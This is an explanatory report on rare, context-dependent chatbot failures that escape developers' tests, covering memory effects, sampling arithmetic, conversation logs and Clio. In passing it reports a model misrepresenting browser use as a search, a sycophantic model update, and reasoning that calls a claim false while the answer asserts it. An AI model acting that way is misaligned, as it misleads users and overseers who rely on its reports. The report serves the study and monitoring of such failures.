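# Language model failures that users meet and developers' tests miss

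## What counts as a long-tail interaction failure

Developers test each new language model before they release it, but users still find faults that the tests missed. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, people complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff who looked into ChatGPT's verbal habits found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, and no drop in test scores had pointed to the change.

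A long-tail interaction failure is an undesired response that depends on the conversation leading up to it and arises in a small or unusual share of real use. The goblins fit this definition because they clustered in chats where the user had picked a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Those chats produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblins, nearly eighty times as many goblins per response as other chats. A goblin does little harm, but other failures of this kind do more. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to delete single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which and wrote code that deleted whole rows without a backup. The user reported losing everything.

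### Why the conversation matters

A language model does not itself retain anything from one message to the next. For every reply, the software around it assembles a single text, which the model continues. This text normally opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that users rarely see (the Nerdy personality was one). It may also include memory, which consists of notes or extracts that the product has stored from the user's earlier conversations. The earlier turns of the present conversation follow, along with the output of any tools the model has called, such as a web search, and the user's latest message. Everything in the conversation up to and including that message is the conversation prefix. Changing any part of the text can change the answer, and even the same text can produce different answers because models usually pick their words partly at random.

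*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier turns affect a model's answers by placing ordinary requests at the end of conversations on related topics, up to eight user turns long. Each request could be understood and answered without the earlier turns. A second model then compared each answer with the one the tested model gave when it received the request alone. If the earlier turns made no difference, each version would win about half the time. GPT-5 Chat's in-conversation answers won 40% of the comparisons, a clear effect, and GPT-5.2's won 48%, a slight one.

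Performance drops more when users give the task itself in pieces over several turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured average drops of 30–40% in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. *Found in Conversation* (2026) has since described a training method that closes 75–100% of the gap on maths problems, so figures like these go out of date quickly.

A model's memory can carry an effect from one conversation into unrelated ones. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), scripted users described a setback, such as a failed exam, blamed it on feedback that had let errors through, and complained of getting reassurance when they needed correction. The model wrote itself a note. With such a note loaded in a fresh session, Claude Opus 4.7 alleged flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, against about 1% without it. Nobody had asked for anything improper. The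 researchers deliberately chose later tasks to which the note should not have applied, so the figures show how much memory can change an answer but not how often this happens to real users.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and had five models give personal advice with and without that history. A memory profile of the user raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured tendency to agree too readily by 45%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

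The same thing happens in finished products. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports a field evaluation in which 800 people pasted identical questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. The researchers also put those questions to the underlying models with no account attached. On a request for company recommendations, the models without an account named Tesla 93% of the time, while the users' chatbots named it 35% of the time. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of whatever else the two apps add. Some failures can happen only when the model has a tool. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

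### The long tail of use

In a long-tailed distribution, a few kinds of item make up much of the total, and a very large number of uncommon kinds make up the rest. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted a sample of conversations with Claude from November 2025 by work task, using a standard US list of the tasks in each occupation. It found more than 3,000 tasks. The ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and the most common, correcting errors in software, accounted for 6%. The other tasks made up the remaining 76%, an average of about one conversation in 4,000 each. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top ten's share had fallen to 19% by February 2026, partly because coding moved to other channels and more casual users signed up.

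The apparent length of the tail depends on how finely one sorts conversations. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into a little over 30 categories by what they produced. Three of these categories (explanations, documents and reports, and guidance) covered 43% of conversations. A test set with a few prompts for every category would look complete but capture almost none of the ways requests for guidance differ.

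What users ask about also changes over the year. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a tester who sampled in May would get few of them.

### What developers check before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the fairly typical set of checks that a new ChatGPT model went through at the time. The first are offline evaluations, which run the model on a fixed set of prompts with no real user, memory or history attached. They are easy to repeat and allow an exact comparison between two versions, but they can only reveal behaviour that the prompts provoke and the scoring measures. OpenAI adds that evaluation prompts across the industry lean towards difficult, severe or adversarial situations, and towards contexts where trouble has already occurred. Such prompts are useful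 for finding the worst cases but give a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will meet a problem.

Staff with long experience with the models also talk to each candidate, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They can follow a conversation wherever it goes and notice odd behavior that nobody had thought to define. But a handful of people can have only a small number of conversations, and they report impressions, which a manager then has to weigh against charts.

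Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or models, to provoke failures. In 2025, OpenAI included it among safety evaluations that dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users.

The last check is an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. It is the only one of the four checks that includes users' real histories and purposes. But the company judges the result by totals of thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of usage, so it misses any fault that doesn't change those totals. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gives a small example of what testing with users adds. The paper introduces a personalised research assistant and uses offline metrics to check matters such as citation accuracy. Sessions with real users then revealed problems that the metrics had missed, including faults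 in the metrics themselves.

Developers have since added to the list. A 2026 system card from Anthropic, the document that accompanies a new model, covers reports from pilot use, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and an automated behavioural audit. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the audit's scores and some rare cases of unwanted behaviour that the internal monitoring caught.

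Nobody can read all the output these checks produce, so developers hand much of the reading to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label another model's responses, for example as failed or not. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge looking for unsafe answers agreed with human labels in about 91% of 855 cases. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had two models label the same 10,000 conversations by whether they had failed and whether the failure was visible. The models agreed 86% of the time when they worked from the raw transcripts, and 94% when they worked from a list of signals, such as a user's expressed frustration, that an earlier pass had extracted. Two models can share a mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the labels are right than agreement with people. Even an error rate of a few per cent matters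 a good deal when the failure occurs once in several thousand conversations.

Judges and human reviewers often also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. It can reveal something the answer conceals, for instance when the model writes there that a claim is false but makes the claim in its answer anyway. OpenAI warns that detecting some behaviours depends on the chain of thought, and that developers may miss them if future models reason less legibly or leave out steps.

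### Three ways to miss a failure

A little notation helps to separate the reasons why a check comes back clean when the fault is there. Take a test of $n$ conversations and sort all possible contexts into kinds. For each kind $c$, let $t_c$ be its share of the test, $u_c$ its share of real use, $f_c$ the chance that the model fails there, and $r_c$ the chance that whoever is checking recognises the failure when it occurs. On average the test will report

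$$n \sum_c t_c f_c r_c$$

failures, while the failure's true prevalence, counted as a share of conversations, is $\sum_c u_c f_c$.

The first sum can be near zero because the failure is rare. Even if the test mirrors real use ($t_c = u_c$) and the checker misses nothing ($r_c = 1$), the prevalence can be so low that $n$ conversations will probably not contain a case. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would appear 0.1 times on average in a sample of a million.

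It can be near zero because of poor coverage. The model fails often in some context, but the test includes little or nothing of that context, so $t_c$ is close to zero where $f_c$ is high. It can also be near zero because of poor recognition. The failure occurs during the test, perhaps many times, but nobody recognizes it as a failure, so $r_c$ is close to zero. Increasing $n$ helps when failures are rare, but it has no effect on a term in which $t_c$ or $r_c$ is zero.

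Even common failures can be missed because nobody recognizes them as failures. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, yet the update had passed offline evaluations and users in the A/B test had liked it. Potts and Sudhof found the same problem in 100,000 logged ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their judge marked 63% of the conversations as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. Newer models fail less, but most of their failures still draw no overt sign from the user. Monitoring that relies on user complaints will miss these failures however many conversations it covers.

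The clearest coverage failures involve language. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews studies in which models often fail reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solve reliably in standardised English. Models also do consistently worse on Indian-language messages typed in Latin letters, as is common, than on the same messages in native script, even when they appear to have understood what the user wants. For people who write in these ways, the failures are frequent and may be obvious. A test set containing only standard English and native scripts would miss them, however many prompts it included and however accurately the responses were judged.

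Many real failures are both rare in testing and easy to overlook. For example, testers who never loaded the Nerdy system prompt would have seen few mentions of goblins, and those who did see one had no particular reason to give the response a lower score.

### Where the subject stops

A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that a user designs to make a model break its rules. Jailbreaks fall outside the subject of this report, although they depend on the conversation and can be rare, because the user is trying to cause the failure and red teams already look for that. This report covers failures that happen to users who want ordinary help. Liang and colleagues point out that the memory failures they describe can occur without an adversary, so there may be no malicious content for a filter to detect.

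Ignorance of obscure facts is also a separate problem, although it has a similar name. Badhe and colleagues use "long-tail knowledge" for information that rarely appears in training text, such as rare diseases or the procedural rules of lower courts. A tester can tell the two problems apart by keeping the request the same and varying what surrounds it. If the model gets the fact wrong no matter how or where someone asks, it lacks the fact. If the error depends on the earlier turns, the memory, the system prompt or the dialect, it is an interaction failure.

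*Remembering More, Risking More* turns this idea into a procedure for memory. The researchers run the same request twice with the same settings, once with memory and once without. They attribute a failure to memory only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without it is safe, and the unsafe content traces back to something in the memory. The last condition matters because two samples from the same model can differ by chance.

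Two of the conversations that Sheahan describes are close to these boundaries. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was, and ChatGPT, relying on outdated sources, confidently named a different earthquake. This first error came from a lack of current information, and the question alone would probably have produced it. But the user questioned the answer several times, and each time ChatGPT stood by it and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. By then the conversation contained a first-hand report that contradicted the sources. ChatGPT didn't take account of that report or even ask about time and place, and that is an interaction failure.

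The other case borders on misuse. A user asked ChatGPT to improve a message pleading with another person for a gift card in a romantic context, a common pattern in scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote a polished version anyway. Sheahan would class the case as human misuse if the user went on to mislead someone with the message, and calls its discovery fortunate, since the judge had flagged the conversation only because the pleas read like the user's own distress. The case is relevant here because ChatGPT changed its stance between turns. This was a small jailbreak if the user kept pressing to wear the caution down, or an interaction failure if the distress was real, but the user's intention can't be determined from the log.

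## Rarity: what a test of a given size can and cannot rule out

How often a test misses a failure through rarity alone is a matter of fairly simple arithmetic.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the prevalence of a failure, counted as a share of messages, and suppose a developer tests the model on $n$ independent messages. Each message avoids the failure with probability $1-p$, so the chance that the whole test contains no failure is

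$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 messages is absent from a 10,000-message test about 90% of the time.

The same formula, run backwards, shows how common a failure could be even though the test was clean. Set the chance of a clean test to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

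The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$, rounded up. If the prevalence were above $3/n$, fewer than one test in twenty would find no failures, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 across the series.

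*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT use. A sample that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that occurs in about 1 in 33,000 conversations. If the failure occurs in 1 in 100,000, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

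Even at these low rates, failures happen often in a heavily used product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, the 1-in-100,000 failure that a 10,000-message test usually misses would occur about 26,000 times a day.

| Messages in a clean test | 95% upper bound on prevalence | Failures a day at that bound | Chance that the test contains a 1-in-100,000 failure |
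|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 7.8 million | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 780,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 78,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 7,800 | over 99.9% |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts. Most of them therefore fall near the top of the table.

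Today's traffic is probably higher. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users, compared with 700 million weekly users in July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) contains shares and rankings but no daily total, so the calculations here still use 2.6 billion.

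The bound describes a worst case, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds can mislead when people reuse them in later calculations. Suppose a developer looks for 50 kinds of failure in 10,000 messages and finds none. Together, the 50 bounds would allow up to 1.5% of all messages to fail, a large overestimate if most of the 50 kinds never happen. The paper advises combining the test with other knowledge and reporting the full range of uncertainty. For a language model, that knowledge might include the previous version's record, so far as the new version resembles it.

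If a checker misses some failures, the upper bound on the failure rate must be higher. For example, if the checker detects only half of all failures and finds none in $n$ messages, the bound is $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

### Why real samples are weaker than they look

The formula assumes that messages are independent, but one user's messages tend to share a language, memory, custom instructions and a way of asking, even across conversations. If a user's settings trigger a failure once, they will probably trigger it again, while most other users may never encounter it.

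Suppose each user contributes $m$ conversations, and let $r$ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two conversations by the same user. The variance of the measured failure rate is then larger than it would be for independent conversations by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)r,$$

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the sample size by this factor gives the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative. For a rare failure, $r$ has a convenient meaning: it is roughly the chance that a second conversation by the same user fails, given that the first one did.

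Suppose a test samples 100,000 conversations, 20 from each of 5,000 users, with an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between conversations from the same user. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the sample gives about as much information as 15,000 independent conversations. If the test finds no failures, it supports an upper bound of about 1 failure in 5,000 conversations. Treating all 100,000 conversations as independent would give 1 in 33,000. A cruder calculation gives a similar bound. If a few users are prone to the failure and meet it in 30% of their conversations, 20 conversations will almost certainly expose a prone user. The test is then effectively a sample of 5,000 people, and finding no failures means that at most about 1 user in 1,700 is prone. Multiplying by 30% gives a rate of at most about 1 in 5,600 conversations.

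The loss is greatest when a small group of testers holds many conversations each. If 50 people hold 2,000 conversations each, even a correlation of 0.05 between conversations by the same person makes the 100,000 conversations equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. The remedy is to spread the sample over more people, ideally with one conversation from each. Chatterji and colleagues did something similar at the level of messages, sampling about 1.1 million conversations and taking one message from each.

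A large test can still include few conversations from some subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies separately to each age group or sex in a trial. By the same logic, if a test of 100,000 conversations finds no failures but includes only 300 conversations in Burmese, the upper bound on the failure rate for Burmese speakers is 1 in 100.

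### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The zero-failure bound concerns a failure that someone has already thought to look for. A developer also wants to know how much failure comes from kinds that aren't on anybody's list. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this from the kinds that turned up exactly once:

$$\text{share of messages with an unseen kind of failure} \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{n}.$$

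Suppose reviewers read 100,000 messages, find 200 failures and sort them into 40 kinds, 12 of which have a single example. An estimated 12 in 100,000 messages, or about 1 in 8,300, would then contain a failure of a kind not on the list. At ChatGPT's volume, that would be about 310,000 messages a day. Dividing the 12 by the 200 failures instead gives the estimated share of failures that belong to unseen kinds, 6%.

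To see why this works, let kind $j$ have prevalence $p_j$. A sample of $n$ messages misses it with probability $(1-p_j)^n$, so the expected share of messages that belong to unseen kinds is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n$. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is $\sum_j n p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Dividing that by $n$ gives $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$, which is almost identical to the first sum.

The estimate assumes that the messages are independent draws from real use, and clustering violates that assumption. If one user triggers the same odd failure five times, a failure that should have counted as a single sighting is left out of that count, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure. A class of failure they can't recognise adds nothing to the count of single sightings.

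The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort failures. Potts and Sudhof sorted tens of thousands of failures into eight broad categories, and the least common category still had ten examples, so the estimate would be zero. That would mean only that the categories are broad enough to hold nearly everything, and a developer would learn nothing from it about particular faults like ChatGPT's goblins. Even with sensible categories, the estimate covers only how often unseen kinds of failure occur, not how many there are or how much harm they do.

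### The argument from software reliability

Rarity is a harder problem for engineers who build aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

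Fixing faults during testing helps less than expected, because engineers remove the most frequent faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while its total time on test rose almost twelvefold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

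Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask directly how long a system will keep working, given that it has worked so far. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for time $t_0$ without failing will survive a further time $t$ with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A test record with no failures gives only a 50% chance that another stretch of the same length will also have none. If we count messages instead of hours, a test of one million messages without a failure gives about a 0.04% chance that a full day of ChatGPT traffic will pass without one. Good reasons to think the failure unlikely would raise that figure, but they have to come from outside the test.

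The argument about the sheer volume of testing applies only weakly to language models. To support a bound of one failure in a billion messages, a developer needs three billion messages without a failure, and ChatGPT's users send that many in a little over a day. Many failures of interest are also far more common than an aircraft engineer would accept, and 300,000 independent messages give a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described a similar change in their own field. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is right. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to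 them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Those other doubts are more serious for language models. Butler and Finelli could treat every output as correct or incorrect against a specification, but no specification settles whether a reply is too familiar in tone. Littlewood and Strigini required test cases that statistically represent operational use, and warned that nobody knew how to apply a reliability figure from one environment in another. Chatbot developers have the same difficulty. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test, in which some users try the model early, can partly correct a mismatch between test and use but doesn't show how use will change over time.

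A repair to conventional software may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except a long further run without failure. Retraining a language model can change its answer to any prompt, so a clean record for the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. Testing is harder still because outputs are random, and a model that passes a prompt once may fail it the next time. Jones and colleagues use this randomness by sampling each prompt many times to forecast failures over more prompts than the test included, although they too assume that the test prompts resemble real ones.

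Adding a second safeguard doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three versions of a program each failed once in a million runs, and did so independently, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But they found no way to establish independence at such low rates without the enormous tests that the calculation was meant to avoid. Some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every version fail, which Littlewood and Strigini give as a reason to doubt independence. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a separate safety filter also assumes that the two fail independently.

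### What a staged release can detect

In a staged release, a developer gives the new model to a small share of users before everyone else. One per cent of ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic is 26 million messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages would appear about 260 times a day, and a failure a hundred times rarer would appear about 18 times a week.

Correlation between messages from the same user hardly changes this. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 26 messages each per week. At that rate, even with a correlation of 0.3, 182 million messages from one week would be equivalent to about 21 million independent ones, so the number of messages is no longer the obstacle to finding rare failures.

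Someone still has to notice these failures. If users gave an overt sign of a failure as rarely as in Potts and Sudhof's sample, about 55 of the 260 daily cases would show one, scattered among 26 million messages. Complaints are also a poor basis for estimating how often failures occur. The drug-safety review cites regulatory guidance against using voluntary reports to estimate rates, and few people will report a minor chatbot fault.

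An LLM judge could read all 26 million messages, but it would make mistakes. If it caught every real case and wrongly flagged 1 message in 1,000, it would raise about 26,000 false alarms a day, a hundred for every real failure. The developer could instead compare the number of flags with the number from an equally large group on the old model, so that the false alarms roughly cancel out. In one day, the 260 extra flags would barely exceed the normal variation between two such groups (a standard deviation of about 230). After a week, the difference would be about three standard deviations, which is fairly convincing. All this assumes that the developer knew what to ask the judge to look for. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had ample exposure, and the company still released the update.

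### Rate, count and severity

A failure this rare often matters little to any one person. Someone who sends 26 messages a week would meet a 1-in-100,000 failure about once in 74 years, and if the failure is only a stray mention of a goblin, it isn't worth worrying about.

But that average applies to each user only if the failure occurs at random. If it occurs only for users whose settings trigger it in 30% of their messages, about 1 user in 30,000, or about 23,000 of 700 million, meets it several times a week and everyone else never does.

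The total harm depends on the number of messages, the failure rate and the harm done in each case. A failure in 1 of 1,000 messages that wastes ten seconds each time takes about 7,200 hours a day from ChatGPT's users. A failure in 1 of 10 million messages happens only 260 times a day, and would have to waste about 28 hours of each person's time to do as much harm. The user who lost a spreadsheet to ChatGPT's macro may well have lost that much work. So the objection holds only for failures that are both rare and minor.

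For grave failures, it makes more sense to decide how many cases would be acceptable and calculate the rate from that. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Suppose a chatbot developer would accept no more than one case a week of some grave failure. At 18 billion messages a week, the rate must be no higher than 1 in 18 billion, and showing this with 95% confidence would take a test of 54 billion messages with no failures. A staged release to 1% of users would take almost six years to collect that many messages, and would reveal the failure only after it had happened to a user.

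## What large conversation logs show, and whom they leave out

A conversation log is a record of real exchanges between users and a model. Because these users wanted help with something, logs contain requests that no tester would think to write, and they give the most direct evidence of how often a failure happens in use. But each log covers only people who used one service and accepted its terms. Most published failure rates also come from LLM judges, which make mistakes.

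### The public logs

Much of the research done outside AI companies relies on WildChat, a collection of 1,039,785 published conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by putting two free chatbots, one running GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations. Visitors needed no account, but they first had to agree that the researchers could collect and publish what they typed. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and replaced each address with a code.

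About 53% of the turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, so some visitors probably came for access to it. Because the service has no accounts, it has no memory of a user's earlier conversations and no personality settings like the one behind ChatGPT's goblins. Failures that depend on either will be missing from the log.

WildChat-4.8M extends the collection to August 2025. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses the 3,199,860 conversations in it that passed a toxicity filter, which removes about a third of the log. In the original WildChat, 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual. The tool also flags talk of self-harm, so the filter may remove some conversations with users in distress along with the sexual ones.

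LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size as the original WildChat. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), it contains conversations with 25 models, collected from a demo of the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. People who visit a comparison site often want to see what a model can do. When Anthropic's researchers sorted both logs by task, they found more conversations that explicitly tested models' abilities and limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat. In that respect, LMSYS-Chat-1M is more like a test set than a record of ordinary use. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for browsing the two logs, shows a distinct cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

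ShareChat is a newer collection of conversations that users had made public through a chatbot's "share" link. It ends in October 2025, and Potts and Sudhof point out that this is still too early to include the models of 2026. Users choose which conversations to share, and they are unlikely to share ones that embarrass them.

A transcript doesn't record what the user wanted or whether the answer worked. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 college student volunteers a browser extension for sending in ChatGPT conversations with notes on their purpose, outcome and satisfaction. Over two weeks, 25 of the students sent in 194 usable conversations and reported that 45 of them (23%) had failed. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that the answers had been wrong about a tenth of the time. Nothing in the transcript pointed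 to a failure, which shows that some failures are visible only to someone who knows what the user was trying to do. The students chose which conversations to send and were told to leave out sensitive ones, so the 23% doesn't describe student use in general.

### Volunteers, templates and short conversations

Researchers need a private log to measure how far WildChat's volunteers differ from other users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used Microsoft's records of Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to its search engine. They sampled about 12,000 people who used Copilot between April and September 2024 and grouped them by the number of days they used it. WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. The researchers measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the subjects people talked about, the divergence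 was 0.19 between WildChat and the heaviest Copilot users and 0.28 between WildChat and the lightest.

The table compares people who used each service on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Share of Bing Copilot conversations | Share of WildChat-4.8M conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 4.7% |
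| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

A failure specific to trip planning would have about a fifth as many chances to appear in WildChat as in a Copilot sample of the same size. Copilot's mix of subjects is also skewed, because a chatbot beside a search box attracts search questions. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of its conversations at the start of the period and 49% at the end. Since neither log represents users in general, a failure rate from one applies only to its own mix of subjects, and anyone estimating the rate for another service must reweight it.

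In the later part of WildChat-4.8M, Potts and Sudhof found more than 200,000 transcripts that open with the same instruction, telling the model that it is an AI named Zexy in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. Their best guess is that somebody used the free service to run a chat program for the game's players. The transcripts all date from April to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson counted 200,698 of them, about 6% of the 3.2 million conversations. They are far less useful for estimating a failure rate than the same number of unrelated conversations would be, because the same instruction shapes every answer.

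The other large group is 145,547 conversations that open with a prompt that went viral in 2023, which tells the model to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Many different people presumably used it, so in one sense these conversations reflect genuine demand. But the prompt seems to have worked badly with the models of the time, which often wrote image prompts that didn't match what the user had specified. A researcher counting failures in the early part of the log would count this same failure many times.

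The two groups can also create false trends. Potts and Sudhof drew 1,000 English conversations from each month, and their final sample of 26,958 included 4,335 Midjourney prompts and 1,654 conversations from the game chat. A judge rated how skilfully each user handled the AI. It rated almost all the Midjourney users "moderate", so that category appeared to shrink when the fad ended. The decline disappeared once the researchers removed those conversations.

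These are only the two largest cases. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in the dataset share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. Some ask for descriptions of films in Russian, while others check whether a text is a job advertisement or tidy up lists of ingredients. Most of these look like requests sent in bulk by software. Hicke and Tomlinson handled them mainly by dropping everything from September 2024 onwards, while Potts and Sudhof kept the later months and removed the two largest groups. Potts and Sudhof add that a company running a chatbot might want to keep even those two groups, since its own service will attract similar traffic.

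WildChat's conversations are short, too. Zhao and colleagues report that 59% consist of a single exchange and 3.7% go beyond ten. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds had two user messages or fewer, and in 3% the user only greeted the model. Very few conversations in this log are long enough to show a failure that takes thirty exchanges to develop. The log also mostly lacks extended work with tools.

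The number of missing sensitive conversations is harder to estimate. People who have just agreed to publication have a reason to hold back, and Sheahan and Carroll mention this as a likely gap. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that WildChat had more sexual and otherwise toxic content than any of the five datasets they compared it with. Anonymity probably encouraged that kind of use, but it may have done less to encourage people to describe a marriage or an illness, because the details could identify them even without a name.

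### How Clio summarises private conversations

AI companies have much better logs, but their users haven't agreed to let researchers read or publish them. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a system in which models read the logs and analysts see only summaries of groups of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

Clio takes a sample of conversations and uses a model to answer a set question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, in a short text that leaves out private details. Software adds facts such as the number of turns. An embedding model then converts each short text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm puts each list in the group whose average is nearest. Another model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary for it, again without private details. Clio then arranges the groups,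 which can number in the thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.

Before analysts see anything, Clio discards every group with too few conversations or accounts. A model also reads the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained after the last step.

Clio sorts conversations on common topics well. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations they had created with known subjects, and it put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

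The privacy thresholds remove the rarest groups by design. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes how an attacker might extract private information from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum size. With that threshold, a pattern must occur at least once in 20,000 conversations to be kept in a sample of a million, or once in 2,000 in a sample of 100,000. The minimum number of accounts also removes failures that happen repeatedly to one person because of something in that person's memory or settings.

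Clio would miss many rare failures even without the thresholds. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, so an unusual one usually ends up among many loosely similar ones. For the user whose spreadsheet macro deleted whole rows, Clio might summarise the task as "write an Excel macro" and group the conversation with thousands of successful requests for macros. The summary of that group would probably not mention lost data. An analyst could have Clio summarise what went wrong in each conversation instead, but would need to have failures in mind from the start. Tamkin and colleagues themselves write that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, however serious.

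Anthropic's safety staff see more than the published results. When they use Clio to look for misuse, they switch off the thresholds and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised people can trace a group back to the accounts in it. They used Clio this way after October 2024, when Claude became able to operate a computer and nobody could list in advance everything that might go wrong. Even with these changes, they can only use Clio to find patterns that many conversations share.

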